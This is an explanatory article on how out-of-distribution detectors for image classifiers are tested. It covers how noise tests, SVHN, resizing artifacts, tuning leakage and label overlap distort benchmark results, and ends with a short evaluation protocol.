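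Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2017 with a smaller network. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to reject SVHN cut the share of SVHN images it accepted from 86.3% to 0.2%. However, the classifier accepted more LSUN images than before (89.5%, up from 86.0%) and nearly as many Gaussian noise images (96.7%, down from 97.2%).

Training with natural images as the outliers worked far better. Lee and colleagues trained an SVHN classifier to reject CIFAR-10 images, and it then also rejected nearly all of Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and Gaussian noise. Before this training, it had accepted between 43.9% and 53.7% of each.

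A network can separate two sets by learning to recognise either one. House numbers all look alike, so recognising them may be the easier solution in both experiments. An SVHN classifier that does this rejects everything else, including noise, while a CIFAR-10 classifier can solve its task by rejecting house numbers and treating everything else as before.

However, Hendrycks and colleagues found that using CIFAR-10 as the outlier set hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, the average AUPR-Out was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and more classes added little. The number of images mattered less once the outlier set was diverse, since 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked nearly as well as a much larger sample.

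A large and varied set of outliers can still fail if all its images share an obvious clue. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that shrinking the outliers with a different method from the one used for the training images could be enough to cause this. The network separated the two sets perfectly during training by detecting traces of the resizing, but did not learn to reject new kinds of OOD image. Photographs with such a clue are little better than noise as outliers. SVHN has much the same weakness as an outlier set for a CIFAR classifier, because the classifier can reject its images just by learning to recognise house numbers.

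## What does a test on noise show about a detector?

A detector should reject every image that contains none of the training classes, so accepting black images or random pixels in a noise test is an error, even if the detector does well on house numbers. Rejecting them shows that it can handle those kinds of image, but shows little about how it will handle photographs of unknown objects.

Some of these errors would matter in use because, as *In or Out?* points out, a broken or covered camera can produce blank images. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) also lists sensor failures and poor lighting among the unexpected inputs that real systems receive. A working camera is much less likely to produce independent random pixels. Accepting such images matters mainly because it reveals a flaw in the score that could also affect more realistic images.

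How much we learn from a detector passing a noise test depends on how often poor detectors also pass. Suppose that 90% of detectors that do well on photographs pass, and so do 80% of those that do badly. If a detector had a 50% chance of being good on photographs before the test, passing raises that chance to only 53%.

These percentages are invented, but results on synthetic images do seem to be a poor guide to results on photographs. *In or Out?* found that only relative Mahalanobis and the cosine-based scores beat MSP fairly consistently on photographs, even though relative Mahalanobis did far worse on the synthetic tests.

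Using more noise images doesn't make a pass more informative about photographs. If a detector accepts none of 400 noise images, its true acceptance rate for that kind of noise is probably below 0.75%. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give a general bound: with $n$ test images, the standard error of FPR95 (here, the share of OOD images accepted) is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

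With 10,000 images, that is half a percentage point. But it includes only the variation from drawing different images, for one trained network and a fixed threshold. Hsu and colleagues tested networks from different training runs on the same kind of noise and found standard deviations of over 40 points.

### Why noise distorts an average

Adding noise tests to a group of photographic tests can change the average result a great deal, even though the photographs are unchanged. The table gives the mean FPR95 from Liang and colleagues' results, first for their five photographic sets and then with uniform and Gaussian noise included.

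| Training set, network and score | Five photographic sets | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, MSP | 39.0% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet, MSP | 37.1% | 31.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10, MSP | 76.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10, ODIN | 50.6% | 36.3% |

The WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 accepts almost no noise, so including the two noise sets lowers its average acceptance rate to about five-sevenths of its average on photographs alone. Someone who saw only the combined average of 28.1% would underestimate how often it accepts photographs by 11 points.

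Including noise also changes which network looks better. DenseNet accepts slightly fewer of the photographs than WRN-28-10, but it accepts more images on average when noise is included. A developer who expects only photographs but relies on that average would choose the wrong network.

On CIFAR-100, including noise in the test makes ODIN's advantage over MSP look much larger. ODIN lowers the average by 26 points on the photographs alone and by 47 points on all seven sets. The second figure depends heavily on the two kinds of noise, which MSP almost always accepts and ODIN almost always rejects.

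An average can also hide a complete failure on one kind of synthetic image. With ViM, the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes accepted an average of 65.4% of the photographs across the 64 classes of NINCO, the hand-checked test set from *In or Out?*. It also accepted every black image, but counting black images as a 65th class would raise the average only to 65.9%.

### Tuning with the wrong outliers

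Noise can also mislead developers before the test. Many detectors have a threshold or other settings that developers choose using example OOD images. If noise is very easy to separate from the training images, it does little to help choose them.

Suppose every noise image scores below 0.4 and every in-distribution image scores above 0.7. Any threshold between those values separates the two groups perfectly, so a test on noise can't show which of these thresholds is better. But the choice affects other images. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would accept an image of a house number that scores 0.6, while one with a threshold of 0.65 would reject it.

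When a detector is tuned on the same kind of image as the test, the result only shows how well it handles outliers it has been fitted to. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN this way, although they kept the tuning images out of the test. They write that the choice of tuning images appears to be unimportant, which may be true among photographs, but their CIFAR-100 DenseNet needed very different temperatures for noise and for photographs.

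Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed a test for this problem using three datasets:

1. They train a classifier, or another model, on the in-distribution images.
2. They choose the detector's settings by separating held-out in-distribution images from one set of outliers.
3. They measure its accuracy on new in-distribution images and a different set of outliers, with equal numbers of each, so random guessing gives 50%.

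They repeated this for 308 combinations of three datasets and compared the results with 46 ordinary tests that used the same outlier set for tuning and testing. A network trained directly to separate in-distribution images from outliers showed the clearest change. Its accuracy was nearly perfect when the test outliers came from the same set as its training outliers, but averaged 68% when they came from a different set.

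The detectors that could fit the tuning outliers most flexibly generally had the most inflated results in the ordinary test. A detector that only thresholds the MSP has one number to adjust, while a neural network trained on the outliers can learn almost any difference between the two sets. Comparing them on the tuning outliers therefore favours the more flexible method.

ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. The detectors' averages include uniform and Gaussian noise as well as photographs, so they don't show how accurate the detectors were on photographs alone. In the first version of *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (2018), the researchers expected noise to be easier to separate from ImageNet than a new breed of dog would be. They also found differences in low-level statistics much easier to detect than differences in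 what an image shows.

OpenOOD now provides separate outliers for tuning. For CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues reserve images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and for ImageNet classifiers they reserve part of OpenImage-O, a collection of varied photographs. On CIFAR, *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) uses 1,000 of the Tiny ImageNet images for tuning and tests on the four far-OOD sets.

Tuning and test data are less separate in some of OpenOOD's other tests. Tiny ImageNet supplies both tuning images and some of the near-OOD test images for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O supplies both tuning images and some of the far-OOD test images for ImageNet. The tuning and test images differ, but images from the same collection may share features that a detector could exploit. Shafaei and colleagues' test would take its test images from a different collection.

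### Photographic tests can mislead too

SVHN is limited as a test in a similar way to noise, because all its images are house numbers from one source. A detector could reject them all by learning what house numbers look like, as the CIFAR classifiers did when they were trained with SVHN images as outliers.

A detector may not even need a trained network to do fairly well on SVHN. *CSI* (Tack et al., 2020) introduces a score that measures only how smooth an image is. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values, then compares the total with the average for the training images:

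$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal N}(x_i-x_j)^2,\qquad s(x)=\left|\mathrm{TV}(x)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\right|$$

Here $\mathcal N$ contains all pairs of neighbours and $M$ is the number of training images. A larger $s$ means the image is more likely to be OOD. The table compares this score's AUROC with that of MSP on a ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set.

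| OOD set | Smoothness | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original resized version | 95.7% | 90.7% |
| ImageNet, original resized version | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| LSUN, new version | 44.1% | 87.5% |
| ImageNet, new version | 52.8% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% |

The smoothness score beats the trained classifier on both of the original resized sets, which Liang and colleagues released. Tack and colleagues found that a faulty resizing procedure had left artificial noise in those photographs. The smoothness score did about as well as guessing, or worse, on new versions that they built with a different resizing method. The new versions also use different photographs, so the resizing may not explain the whole change.

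On SVHN, the smoothness score is less than three points behind MSP, so a good result there can come from a very simple property of the images. This doesn't mean that MSP works by measuring smoothness, since MSP also does well on CIFAR-100, where smoothness is almost useless. A good result on noise can also come from a simple property. In uniform noise, the average squared difference between neighbouring values is one-sixth, far more than in most photographs, so the smoothness score should reject it easily.

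Three of the five photographic sets in the ODIN averages are resized ones, so leaving out the noise doesn't fully solve the problem there.

Photographic test sets can also contain classes that a detector should accept. *In or Out?* reports a manual check of 400 random images from each of several sets used to test ImageNet classifiers. For each set, the table gives the share of checked images that showed an ImageNet class and the lowest FPR95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained from 21 scores on EVA02-L, a large pretrained transformer.

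| Test set | Images showing an ImageNet class | Images accepted by the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |

Some of the overlap comes from the labels. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". In other images, a familiar object appears only in the background, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

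If the sample of 400 is typical of Places, the best score must reject more than half of the images that show an ImageNet class. Otherwise it would accept more than 25.3% of the set. Rejecting these images is an error under the definition of OOD in *In or Out?*, even if the object is small or partly hidden, but the benchmark counts it as a success.

This can also make a better classifier look worse. In one test photograph, a vision transformer recognised oranges behind a flying fox and accepted the image. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the same photograph a squirrel monkey with low confidence and rejected it. The benchmark counts the transformer's answer as wrong and the ResNet's as right, although oranges are an ImageNet class.

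The opposite mistake is to train on a class that the test treats as unknown. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a document benchmark where this produced an AUROC of 32.6%. Removing the class from the training data and refitting the detector raised the AUROC to 91.1%. The paper's check of 24 standard pairs of in-distribution and OOD sets flagged only one, an intrinsically hard near-OOD pair, so the problem seems uncommon.

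Pretraining makes it harder to say which images are new to a network. Krumpl and colleagues warn that test images from ImageNet-21K may be familiar to networks pretrained on that collection, which could inflate their results. *In or Out?* found that pretraining helped about as much with test classes absent from ImageNet-21K as with those that occur in it.

Noise avoids most of these problems because random pixels have almost no chance of forming a recognisable object. But a test on noise can still be too easy, and a test on photographs that differ from the training set in source as well as content may also be too easy.

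Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for OOD images inside ImageNet's validation set, which removed much of the difference in source. They found 655 mislabeled images that showed an identifiable object outside the thousand classes. With the best of the 21 scores, EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of these images, compared with 16.9% of NINCO images.

These photographs are unusually difficult because people had already mistaken them for an ImageNet class. More than half show a close relative of the originally labeled class, such as a different breed. They are a good test of fine distinctions, but the 65.0% is not an estimate for unknown objects in general.

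The other figures for EVA02-L are probably optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best scoring method separately for each test set. They chose ViM for iNaturalist plants, NNGuide for Places and a version of the Mahalanobis score for Textures. A user who doesn't know what unfamiliar images will appear has to choose one method in advance.

### Ways to report the results

*In or Out?* proposes leaving synthetic images out of the average and reporting separately how many synthetic tests a detector fails. There are 17 tests, and a detector fails one if it accepts more than 10% of the images. A strong detector should fail none. Separate reporting keeps easy passes on noise from lowering the average error rate, and keeps an average over many tests from hiding a failure on blank images.

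The number of failed tests doesn't show how badly a detector failed each one. A detector that accepts 11% of a synthetic set and one that accepts all of it both have one failure. Several tests may also expose the same weakness, so four failures don't necessarily mean four separate faults. Naming the failed tests and giving the acceptance rates would solve both problems.

For photographs, *In or Out?* recommends reporting results for each class along with the mean. The best detector in that study combined a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, 91% of the cat-faced spiders and 84% of the donuts. Someone building a food classifier would learn more from the result on donuts than from the mean over all 64 classes.

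OpenOOD reports separate averages for near and far groups. The original version, *OpenOOD* (2022), places images in the far group if they also have an obviously different style. When the training set is CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN are in different groups, but the far average still combines SVHN with three other sets, so a 20-point drop on SVHN would lower that average by only five points.

Putting noise in the far group would make that average harder to interpret. ICONIC-444, a collection of photographs from an industrial sorting machine, has a better arrangement, in which Krumpl and colleagues divide the OOD images into near, far, extreme and synthetic groups. The extreme group contains photographs from other datasets, and the synthetic group has 12,500 images of 25 types. A further 10,000 images are for validation.

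Grouping the results makes it easier to see what kind of failure a detector has, but each group's average can hide differences between its members, so the groups and individual results are most useful together.

### Should benchmarks keep noise tests?

Current benchmarks differ in whether they include synthetic images. ICONIC-444 does, while Rozumnyi and colleagues compare 15 sets of natural images and use neither noise nor SVHN. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) still lists SVHN as a far-OOD set for CIFAR classifiers, but larger and more varied photographs have mostly replaced SVHN in tests of ImageNet classifiers.

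There are good reasons to leave noise out of a benchmark that compares detectors on unknown objects. Many detectors reject noise perfectly, so it often can't separate good detectors from mediocre ones. When results do differ, the cause may be that the noise images' scores form one tight cluster, whose position can change between training runs. A developer could also add a smoothness check that rejects random pixels without making the detector any better at recognising unfamiliar objects.

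Even a real camera fault may not require a better OOD detector, because a separate check could reject completely black, white or grey images before they reach the classifier. If a system already has such a check, the detector's failure on tests with those images matters less.

Tests on synthetic images take little effort to run and can reveal faults that tests on photographs miss. One ConvNeXt accepted every black image when used with ViM, but on NINCO it did about equally well with ViM and MSP. A benchmark without synthetic images would therefore not have revealed ViM's failure.

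Tests on synthetic noise are useful as a safety check, and keeping their results separate avoids distorting the comparison on photographs. Averaging the two sets of results is much harder to justify, because the average then depends on how many kinds of noise the benchmark's designers happened to include.

### A short protocol

1. Choose the detector's settings using photographs from a collection that does not appear in the final test. Don't tune on noise alone.
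2. Set the threshold using held-out in-distribution images, for example so that it accepts 95% of them, and keep it fixed for every test.
3. Test black, white, grey and single-colour images, along with several kinds of sharp and smoothed noise. Describe how you made them, give the acceptance rate for each type and name every type above 10%.
4. Test photographs from several sources, including objects similar to the training classes. Remove images that show a training class, and report each set or class before giving an average over the photographs only.
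5. Run the smoothness score on the same photographs. If it separates a set about as well as the detector does, look for resizing faults or other simple differences before treating the result as evidence that the detector recognises unknown objects.
6. Repeat the tests on several training runs when comparing methods. Before using a detector, test the exact network and threshold that you plan to use.
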